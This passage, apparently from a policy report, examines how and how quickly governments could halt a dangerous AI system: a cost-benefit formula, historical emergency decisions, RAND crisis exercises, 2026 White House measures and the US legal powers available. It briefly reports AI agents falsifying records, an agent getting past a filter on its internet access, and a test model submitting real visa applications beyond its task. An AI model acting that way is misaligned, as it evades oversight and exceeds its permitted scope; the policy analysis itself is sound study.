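Officials may therefore have to decide on a halt before they know whether the danger is real. They can stop the system at once, or wait for a check that will settle the matter and stop it then if necessary. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on:

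- p is the chance that the alarm is real.
- L is the loss that a halt now would prevent.
- C is the cost of the halt.
- d is the share of L that occurs while officials wait for the check.

Halting now costs C whether or not the alarm is real. Waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false. If it is real, waiting costs dL, the harm done in the meantime, plus C for the halt that follows. On average, waiting therefore costs p(dL + C). Acting now is better if this is more than C, which simplifies to:

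pLd > (1 − p)C

The left side is the average harm that waiting would allow, and the right side is the average loss from halting a system that turns out to be harmless.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the alarm has a 5% chance of being real, the loss would be 50 units and the halt would cost 1. If half the loss would occur during the check (d = 0.5), the left side is 1.25 and the right side is 0.95, so officials should act now. If only a tenth would occur (d = 0.1), the left side falls to 0.25 and they should wait.

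The evidence is equally weak in both examples, but the answer differs because it depends on how fast the harm builds up compared with how long the check takes. If the harm built up evenly over ten days, d = 0.5 would mean a five-day check and d = 0.1 a one-day check. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal five days after receiving OpenAI's email.

The same inequality gives the lowest probability at which a halt is worthwhile, C / (C + dL). This is about 4% with the five-day check and about 17% with the one-day check, so a government that can investigate quickly can require better evidence before ordering a halt. The faster check also reduces the average cost of the right choice from 1 (an immediate halt) to 0.3 (waiting).

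This is a good reason to arrange experts, access and contacts in advance. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government's ability to handle AI threats, uses counter-terrorism and pandemic planning as models because experts in those fields also prepare for events whose form and timing they can't predict. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that uncertainty about the dangers of advanced AI calls for better-informed policymakers and a fast response.

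L includes only harm that a halt can still prevent. By the time the Australian government heard of the Medicare breach, that intrusion was long over, and halting the agent would not have undone it. A late warning can make a halt pointless even when the original danger was serious.

OpenAI now uses a rule that fits this reasoning. When a severe alert comes in, its staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff must now justify continuing, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule makes sense because pausing an internal test causes little disruption. Withdrawing a product causes much more, so the same rule would be harder to justify for a government.

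The calculation leaves out several things that matter to a government. Nobody can measure p, because there have been too few AI emergencies to show how often an alert like that of 27 June comes before a real attack. Two experts might reasonably put the chance at 1% and 20%. The check also may not establish whether an attack is real, since the agents in the Hugging Face case had learned to falsify some of their records.

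Mistaken halts also accumulate. If each alarm has a 5% chance of being real, about 19 in every 20 halts will be mistaken. Under the invented figures, acting now is still slightly better than waiting when d is 0.5. But after several false alarms, companies may obey more slowly or report less, and if this raised the total harm from each halt by about a third, waiting would be better.

Concern for their own careers could also make officials too slow to act. A mistaken halt angers customers and perhaps leads to a lawsuit, and nobody thanks officials for a disaster they prevented. After a disaster, the pressure would probably reverse, and officials might halt anything that looked suspicious.

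Finally, the formula produces strange results when the possible loss is enormous. If L is a million times C and d is 0.5, it justifies a halt whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about one in 500,000. Almost any anonymous tip would pass that test, so anyone who wanted to shut down a competitor would only need to describe a large enough catastrophe. A legal minimum of evidence would prevent this, but it could also block halts that the formula clearly justifies. California's proposed standard of compelling evidence, for instance, would probably rule out a halt when the chance of an emergency is only 5%.

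## Why the decision goes to the top, and whether leaders can decide in time

A standard of evidence is useful only if somebody has the job of applying it, and in the United States nobody has that job for AI. Agencies would probably pass a tester's warning from one to another until it reached someone who could settle the matter, which in a serious case means the president.

### Why officials would pass the decision upwards

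Several departments would have a stake in a halt, and they want different things. The Commerce Department both promotes American technology abroad and restricts its export. The Pentagon may rely on the model that another agency wants to stop, and the Treasury worries about the markets. Cabinet secretaries can't overrule one another, so a dispute between them would go to the president, who can overrule any of them.

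The same difficulty arises inside a single department. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force whose duties include keeping AI investigations by the department's offices from interfering with each other, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). China's government has far more power over its companies, yet it has divided the supervision of AI among the internet regulator, two ministries, the planning commission and other agencies, as the Slovenian newspaper Delo explains in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

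Doubts about legal authority are another reason the decision goes to the top. An official who stops a company's work under a law Congress wrote for another purpose may lose in court, and few civil servants want to sign such an order alone. Some emergency statutes also give the power specifically to the president, so a subordinate can only recommend using it.

A halt could also cause heavy losses in financial markets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November. Investors were reacting to a change of management. They might react at least as badly if the government closed a leading developer's data centres, so any Treasury secretary would want to know beforehand.

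A halt can also affect other countries, as the June order did. If officials suspect a foreign government of controlling a rogue system, shutting it down becomes part of a military crisis.

Finally, the bystanders whom a halt harms can vote against a president, but they have no such hold over a deputy assistant secretary.

However, a large company can reach a president more easily than a technical official. Lau and colleagues report that after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, Trump personally lobbied the board to bring him back, and the board reinstated him within 11 days. A president who intervenes like that for a company might find it hard to judge a request to shut down its customers.

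### An official authorised in advance

The government could instead authorise one official to order a halt when certain conditions are met. Most of the reasons for going to the president are problems that could be resolved before an emergency. For example, Congress could name the responsible agency, which would settle the rivalry between departments and much of the argument about legal authority.

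Accountability doesn't require the president to make every decision. A president who chooses which official can order a halt, and approves the conditions for ordering one, is still accountable for the result, just as presidents are accountable for air traffic controllers whose decisions they never see.

The economic argument depends on how much the order would stop. An official could reasonably act alone to pause one company's internal test, but a politician should probably weigh the closure of a data centre, at least if it would last more than a day or two.

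Judgments about the military and foreign consequences of a halt are the hardest to delegate. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every way a halt might alarm China or weaken American forces, and a technical official won't know what diplomats are negotiating that week.

Delegation also has weaknesses. The conditions might not fit an unforeseen emergency, and a company's chief executive could still call the president, who might then overrule the official. Even so, delegation would save a good deal of time if the halt came before the call.

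### Three fast decisions

Governments have stopped large systems before, and the speed varied with who had to decide.

By 9.03 am on 11 September 2001, hijackers had flown two aircraft into the World Trade Center. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, banned all take-offs nationwide at about 9.25. At 9.42 its command centre learned that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Within minutes Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, told controllers to land every aircraft at the nearest airport. It was his first day in the job, and he did not wait for approval from the transportation secretary or the president. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely, and by 12.16 pm American airspace was clear of civilian traffic.

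The decision to shoot down hijacked airliners did go to the top that morning, because fighter pilots needed authority from the president or somebody acting for him. The 9/11 Commission concluded that Vice President Dick Cheney gave it between 10.10 and 10.15. The last hijacked plane had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10.03. It made sense to require higher authority for this order than for the order to land planes, even if that caused delay, because shooting down a plane kills its passengers, while landing it early only inconveniences them.

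The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX took much longer. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed and killed 157 people, the new model's second fatal crash in less than five months. China told its airlines to stop flying the plane by 6 pm the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That same day the FAA said its review had found no basis for a grounding, and Boeing's chief executive called Trump to vouch for the aircraft. On 13 March the FAA received new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data showing that the two flights had moved in similar ways. Trump announced the grounding at about 2.30 pm, roughly 85 hours after the crash, and the FAA, under acting administrator Daniel Elwell, issued the order.

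The danger at Silicon Valley Bank was visible in its accounts. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, 9 March 2023, and had asked for about $100 billion more by the next morning. California's banking regulator closed the bank that Friday and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000. Most of the bank's deposits were above that limit, and officials feared runs on other banks. At 6.15 pm on Sunday, before Asian markets opened, the government promised to protect every depositor. By law, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's had to recommend this exception, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had to approve it after consulting President Joe Biden.

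| Decision | Sign of danger | Time until the order | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing all aircraft, 2001 | Second tower hit, 9.03 am | About 40 minutes | Ben Sliney, FAA operations manager |
| US grounding of the 737 MAX, 2019 | Second fatal crash | About 85 hours | The FAA under Daniel Elwell; Trump announced it |
| Closing Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | $42 billion withdrawn in a day | About a day | California's banking regulator |
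| Protecting all its deposits, 2023 | The bank's closure | A little over two days | Janet Yellen, with two boards and after consulting Biden |

Sliney's order was unprecedented, but controllers were familiar with the work it required. They stop take-offs and divert flights whenever a thunderstorm closes an airport, and they can speak to pilots by radio. No US agency has a comparable link to everyone running a frontier model, or routine opportunities to practise halting those models.

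Regulators knew which airlines owned 737 MAX planes and could recognise a second similar crash as a warning. AI has no agreed warning sign like this. State officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* said that even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The bank regulators could track whether a bank had enough money to pay its depositors, and a bank that can't pay them has to close. A statute specified whose agreement the regulators needed, and the FDIC had closed hundreds of banks since 2008. Because the markets were shut for the weekend, they had until Monday morning to work out a plan, whereas an AI agent can go on working through the weekend.

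These cases make governments look faster than they usually are, because the table measures time only from when the danger was obvious. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the model could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it, but the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed. Officials who dealt with the collapse in a weekend had known about some of its causes for more than a year.

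### What happened in crisis exercises

RAND has put officials through simulated AI emergencies to find out how they would respond. Its Infinite Potential series simulates meetings of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. Each exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Girven, a researcher on the project, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

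*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, the scenario closest to a shutdown, that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half, a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents without an owner carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

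The players were delayed most by trying to find out who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to mobilise forces to deter a move on Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks before it spread further. They could hardly do both, and the wrong choice would have made the right one much harder, which explains the delay better than indecision does.

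The players identified several measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. In principle, a government could order those at once and debate China's role later. But the players didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to switch them off selectively. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was too general to show which systems to disconnect. They concluded that the United States had neither a plan for such a shutdown nor the means to carry one out.

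Uncertainty did not always make the players cautious. When they feared further attacks, they leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it caused disruption. This is some evidence that leaders will sometimes act before they are sure, but 26 people had already died in the scenario. A government with a suspicious alert and no victims would be under far less pressure to act.

The exercises can't show how many hours a real decision would take. The game skips a week between its halves, nobody's career depends on the outcome, and the players only recommend a course of action to an imaginary president. The exercises are more useful for showing that groups with quite different members ran into the same gaps.

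In another RAND *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Shutting down the AI would be of little use once the pandemic had begun.

Longer games focus more on rivalry. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent countries and companies developing AI over several years. The facilitators observed that races between players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These observations are best read as informed opinion.

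The Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise of this kind in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls on governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, though it presents its findings as preliminary.

### Whether governments are fast enough

Optimists can point to Sliney's 40 minutes and to the June order, for which the Commerce Department needed only a letter. They expect that a government that wants to stop something will find a way, and that the legal basis will follow. Trump seems to agree. In September he wrote that his government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

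That is an argument for leaving the decision at the top, and it makes the outcome depend on what the president wants. In September, Trump wanted speed. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported. His usual reason was competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

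A president who refuses to slow the whole industry may still be willing to stop one dangerous system. Trump's administration had forced two models offline three months earlier. But the fear of losing a race could affect the decision in an emergency, especially if the system were the country's best model and the evidence were weak. Officials would have to tell the president that the danger justified giving up part of the lead he had promised to keep.

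They might not have the expertise to make that case. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, Delo reports. RAND's players noted that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, so the government would probably need the companies' help to analyse a rogue model. A company advising on its own model would have a conflict of interest.

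Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the National Security Agency to build up this knowledge by reviewing powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that under his bill, which he introduced in November with Representative Mike Lawler, the agency would have 30 days for a review and could take up to 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model. This rule protects companies from slow officials, but in an emergency a similar default would let the system run if the government failed to decide in time.

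AI could also shorten the time available by speeding up its own development. If models do more of the research, new abilities might appear between one briefing and the next. Officials have no systematic way to anticipate this. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies tell the government how they use AI to build new models. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is considering disclosure and audit requirements for the same practice.

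It is uncertain how much AI would speed up AI development. OpenAI's agents are still unreliable at research tasks that take a few hours, so a sudden leap within days seems unlikely for now. It seems more plausible that governments would have several weeks or months less to act, which would most affect the slow parts of the process, such as writing rules.

The two sides are partly talking about different stages. The precedents are good evidence that an official can issue an order within hours of an obvious disaster, but poor evidence that a government will act on a warning beforehand. The 737 MAX is a fairly clear case of a government that didn't. If an AI system copies itself to other computers, there may be little time between the first obvious harm and when a halt stops working, so the pessimists have the stronger case for that danger.

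### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House responded to the incidents of summer 2026 with an agreement and a task force. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

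The accord at first had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that by the end of the year the companies would set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and by the same date they will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review their compliance.

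Better controls might prevent an emergency, and an auditor might notice one. But Delo points out that the Accord does not require companies to notify a regulator of an incident, and none of its commitments lets an official order a halt. The six signatories also did not include Microsoft or Amazon, which run much of the world's cloud computing and whose help the government might well need in a shutdown.

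Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so a warning that reaches Clayton needs few further steps to reach the president.

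The Super Intelligence Force has a modest mandate. Citing its charter, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Force will review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers (Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). It coordinates other agencies and does not regulate companies itself (Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*). It adopted the charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

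The Force dealt with its first incident before that meeting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department did not process the applications, and its systems remained secure.

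Clayton said that officials "immediately" told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a recurrence, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force also announced that developers must disclose incidents at once and that it would not tolerate late notification. The officials reacted quickly, but to old events, since the last application dated from August. It is also unclear what the Force could do to a company that did not report an incident, because no federal law requires such reports.

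Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is designing a system through which companies would warn the government. In October, Clayton said the Force was considering making reports mandatory. By mid-November, Michael was reporting progress on national standards for the reports. The Force was also seeking ways for banks, power companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences (Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

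If the system works, it would give officials one place to send a warning and a group of senior people who already know each other, which could save hours or days. The Force has not announced who would order a halt if Michael's system produced an alarming report at the weekend.

Congress is also preparing to respond faster. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents and inform other lawmakers. The caucus may help Congress write better laws after an emergency, but it can't order a halt.

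### Companies that stopped themselves

A developer can halt its own AI systems before any government process starts, and it needs no legal basis to do so. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made much the same point in September when industry leaders asked for a slowdown. If their unreleased models were scary enough, he wrote, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

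On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use in which they could operate tools. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised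 limits in tests.

No government ordered any of these pauses. This supports the view that companies stop sooner than states, which will probably remain true as long as the danger is visible mainly from inside the company. But the wider pause came up to five days after the September incident, and the August pauses came weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

A voluntary pause is weak because the company decides what it covers and when it ends. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether they are good enough. A company that misjudges the danger will also misjudge the pause, as OpenAI did when it restarted its hacking tests too early in July.

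Competition adds to the problem, because a company that pauses may lose customers to those that don't. The stock market can add to it too, because managers with new shareholders may find it harder to explain a long halt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that he would delay the company's listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, while Anthropic filed for its own listing in October. But Sacks argued that companies face enormous product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and this gives even a selfish company some reason to stop.

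A government order would bind a reluctant company and its competitors alike, but it takes longer than a developer's own decision to stop. The best approach is for the developer to stop first and the state to then make sure that the halt lasts as long as it should.

### Gaining time in advance

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to avoid having to make these decisions so quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, he argued that the industry should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety measures can catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

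Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Nobody can check this prediction yet. If he is right, the danger could arrive as early as March 2027, a month after the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run out.

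Pacing could give the government more time to prepare. Suppose a certain danger will appear once the length of task AI can handle has doubled twice more, and that this length keeps doubling every 131 days, as METR has estimated. The government then has 262 days. If AI-driven research halved the doubling time, the government would have 131 days, hardly more than the Force needs for its recommendations. If the companies halved their pace instead, the government would have 524 days.

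The number of doublings is invented, and METR's measure tracks ability rather than danger. The calculation also assumes that every leading developer slows down. Amodei accepts that one company acting alone would not be enough, and wants democratic governments to agree on standards and negotiate with China. Trump answers that China would use any pause to catch up. Sacks suspects that such rules would mainly protect established companies from newer ones. His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is an established company, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger, which several of his competitors say they recognise.

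An extra 262 days would be enough time to run more exercises, agree on which warnings justify a halt and find out who can switch off what. Government lawyers could also decide which existing statute a halt would rest on. The time would be too short to pass anything like the EU's AI Act.

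## What United States law already allows

No federal statute specifically lets anyone halt an AI system, so the government would have to adapt laws that Congress wrote for exports, wars, industrial shortages and government purchasing. Most of these laws can bind a company within days, and some within minutes. The bigger problem is that several don't cover an American company that trains or runs a model inside the United States for its own use, which is the case that most worries people who fear a loss of control over AI.

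### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export licence. The department usually does this through public rules, but it can also notify a single company privately through an is-informed letter, like the one behind the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that a public rule often follows.

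A senior Commerce official can issue the notice without declaring an emergency, but must find an unacceptable risk that the export would contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain foreign military uses. The department's regulations allow oral notice as long as a written version follows within two working days, so in principle a phone call could bind a company. Anyone who deliberately disobeys faces up to 20 years in prison.

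Congress also exempted most decisions under this Act from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it can't use the usual argument that the agency reasoned badly.

This power applies only to exports. Exports include releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The June order on Anthropic's models could therefore cover foreign nationals in the country, including the company's own employees, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes. A similar letter about an unfinished model could bar foreign engineers from working on it. The training run might slow down badly, but the company could legally continue it with its American staff.

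It is also unsettled whether answering a foreign customer's prompt counts as an export, since the customer receives text, not the model. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power over the internet was not in itself an export, and a developer could cite that advice in court.

### Emergency economic powers

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how the president can use emergency powers found in other statutes, but doesn't itself give the president power to stop anything. The president signs a proclamation, publishes it and names the statutes he intends to use. The Act doesn't define an emergency, and courts rarely question a president's judgment that one exists. A declaration takes effect at once and expires after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto the measure.

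The most useful statute that a national emergency declaration makes available is probably the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president must find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. He can then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit dealings in property that foreigners have an interest in, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court rules IEEPA does not authorize president to impose reciprocal* (2026). An order can take effect as soon as he signs it.

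The government could fairly easily act against a foreign developer's model. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to ban the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. Existing customers could still receive updates for about three months.

An American developer is harder to reach because both the threat and the property need a foreign connection. Foreign investors or customers might count as having an interest in the developer's property. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity, reasoning that the people meant to benefit from its money were abroad. That case is very different from one involving a software company with some foreign shareholders. If any foreign shareholding were enough, the president could reach almost every company on the stock exchange. If the danger came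 from an American model on American servers, with no foreign involvement, the government would also struggle to show a threat from abroad.

IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", so the president may not use it to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of things like films, books and photographs. Two federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers to foreign customers, and perhaps the model's weights, are also informational materials. The argument is reasonable for a chatbot that writes essays but much weaker for an agent that breaks into computers. It would hardly help with a training run that sends nothing out of the country.

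The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA on 20 February 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that when Congress grants a power to impose tariffs, it does so clearly and with limits. Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law* reports that he said the Court was deciding only about tariffs. A shutdown order is closer to the statute's wording than a tariff is, because the Act lists the powers to block and prohibit.

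Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. He wrote that there was "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs* (2026). Only two other justices relied on the doctrine, so lower courts don't have to follow this reasoning. If they do, they might uphold an order against one dangerous model as too minor for the doctrine to apply, but an order to stop all frontier training could well be struck down.

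### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the government could get the supplies it needed. Presidents have delegated its main powers to cabinet departments, with Commerce handling most industrial goods. An official can issue an order without anyone declaring an emergency, but must find that the order is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure.

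The government mostly uses the Act to place priority orders, which a company must fill before its other orders. After a disaster, the Commerce Department's rules can give the company as little as six hours to accept or reject such an order. Officials could use one to claim a data centre's computing power for their own work, which might displace a training run, though this would be an indirect way to stop it.

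Of the existing federal powers, the Act's allocation power probably comes closest to letting the government halt an American company's training run in an American data centre. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can require a company to stop producing something or forbid it to use particular facilities. No foreign connection is needed.

No official has tried to use the Defense Production Act to halt an AI system. The developer would have a good argument against such an order, because the Act exists to direct scarce resources to national defence, and officials halting a dangerous model don't want the resources. To control a whole civilian market, such as the one for AI chips, the president would also have to find that the material was scarce and that defence needs could not otherwise be met. An order to a single company might avoid that requirement. Most of the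 Act's powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

The Act can also help the government find danger. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or some other national emergency. The president can close facilities that communicate by wire only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. Either kind of closure can begin as soon as the president issues the proclamation and the order, but the government must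 compensate the owners.

Internet cables are wires in the ordinary sense, so a president might order a network company to cut a data centre's connections. This would help against an agent attacking other computers. This power would do little to stop a training run, which can continue inside the building without the public internet, unless a court accepted that the data centre was itself a communications facility.

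The trigger also fits some AI emergencies poorly. A president could plausibly proclaim a threat of war if officials had traced an AI attack to another state. Proclaiming one because an experiment at an American company had gone wrong would stretch the meaning of the phrase, and it might alarm foreign governments during a crisis. No president has used section 706 to shut down part of the internet.

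### A court order

The Justice Department can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, just as a private victim can. The judge weighs the strength of the case, the risk of irreparable harm, and the public interest. If the judge issues the order without hearing the other side, it lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Once they learn of the order, the defendant and anyone actively helping the defendant must obey it.

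In April 2011, the government took an action that closely resembled halting a rogue AI agent. Criminals had infected many computers with Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords. A judge in Connecticut allowed the government to replace the criminals' command servers with its own and send infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the program. The Justice Department relied on laws against fraud and illegal interception of communications.

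A court can order almost any kind of halt, including a domestic one, but the government first needs a legal claim. It had one against Coreflood's operators, who were plainly committing crimes. No federal statute forbids training a dangerous model, so a judge might have no ground to stop a training run until the model hurt somebody. The government could cite *In re Debs*, an 1895 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a railway strike because the strike obstructed interstate commerce and the mail. An AI agent that was crippling networks might count as a similar obstruction, but a worrying test result would not.

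For all its limits, this route has one clear advantage over the others. A judge has looked at the evidence before the halt begins.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The government can also refuse to buy from a company. Under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, the defence secretary can exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems as a "supply chain risk". He must find in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) provides a similar power that could extend to all federal contracts, according to the legal site Lawfare.

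Neither statute can halt a model, because the company can keep training it and selling it to everyone else. But in 2026 the Pentagon used both against Anthropic, the first American company to receive the designation (Quartz, 2026). The resulting lawsuits are good evidence of how courts respond when the government moves fast against an AI developer.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production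 Act to compel it to provide its services. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

At 3.47 pm on the 27th, Trump posted an order to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Some agencies cut off access the same day. The Pentagon wrote its four-page risk assessment afterwards and dated it 2 March. Its formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March.

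Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within weeks and issued a permanent injunction on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing. She also found that section 3252 covers the risk of sabotage by an adversary, that the Pentagon had not shown such a risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

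But the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build restrictions into Claude that blocked military tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" by a contractor, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

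Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The court thought it was enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates, reasoning that would apply to almost any AI supplier.

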